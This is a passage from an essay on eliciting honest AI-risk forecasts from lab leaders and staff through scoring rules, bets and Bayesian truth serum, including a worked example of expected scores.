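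The penalty still has to be larger than the gain from slanting. If each full point cost her company $1 million, reporting 5% would cost it an expected $22,500, which it would gladly pay to keep a large customer. A long record would be more useful than a fine. If a lab gives 40 possible incidents a 5% chance each and eight of them happen, its forecasts were far too low. But no one can tell from the score whether the lab was slanting or honestly overconfident without also seeing its private forecasts.

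Scoring forecasts to reward accuracy fails completely for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2040. She will be scored only if it doesn't, and in that case a forecast of 0% gets the lowest penalty. She therefore does best by giving Huang's answer of 0%, and so would someone who believed 1% or 90%.

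Near-term forecasts are a poor way to test views about existential risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts differed by roughly a factor of ten on existential risk, as Kauk notes. On a question that has since been resolved, experts gave an average chance of 8.6% that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that standard in summer 2025. But the institute's 2025 review found no clear relation between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. A lab could show that it understands break-outs by predicting the next six perfectly and still hold any view about extinction.

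### Bets

In *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Alex Tabarrok calls a bet "a tax on bullshit", because it costs an insincere speaker more than a sincere one. Someone could test Amodei's fear of a huge botnet by offering him a bet that pays $9 for every $1 he stakes if a botnet does more than $100 billion of damage by September 2027. The bet is worth taking only if he puts the chance above 10%. Turning down a similar bet that pays $4 for every $1 would show that he puts it below 20%. A series of offers could estimate his belief fairly closely, provided that he cared only about the money.

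Lab leaders care about more than the money at stake. A million-dollar bet would be cheap advertising for a billionaire who wanted to look worried, or to look calm. It could also serve as insurance. Anthropic might lose a great deal in such an attack, so Amodei could sensibly bet that one will happen even if he thought the chance was only 5%, much as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. A lab leader might also refuse to bet against an attack that he thought very unlikely, because he would have to pay out just when his company was in trouble. Someone who bet on extinction couldn't collect if he won.

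### A truth serum for questions without answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed *Bayesian truth serum*, a way to reward people for answering honestly when nobody can check their answers. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose staff at a lab are asked whether they put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. They all know that the true share who do is either 60% or 20%, and that the two were equally likely beforehand. A worried employee takes her own worry as a sign that worry is common and predicts that 50% will say "yes", while a calm employee predicts 33%. The score for an answer is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the share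 of staff who gave that answer divided by the geometric average of the shares they predicted for it. If everyone else is honest, each employee can expect the following score.

| Employee | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Calm | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do better by telling the truth, and the method doesn't require waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, so it works for questions about extinction, where scores and bets fail. It shows what people believe, including anything they have talked themselves into, but can't show whether they are right.

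In 2012, Drazen Prelec, Leslie John and George Loewenstein tested an incentive for honesty in a survey of more than 2,000 research psychologists about their own misconduct. They told some of the psychologists that honest answers would increase a donation to a charity they had chosen. Among those with this incentive, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others.

A lab's staff would be harder to persuade if they thought the result might move the share price, since a charitable donation is small compared with the value of their shares. The method also needs a fairly large group, so it could be used on Anthropic's 5,300 employees but not on half a dozen chief executives. And it assumes that people don't coordinate their answers. If a company persuaded all its staff to say "no" and to predict that everyone else would too, they would all score zero and not be penalized for lying.
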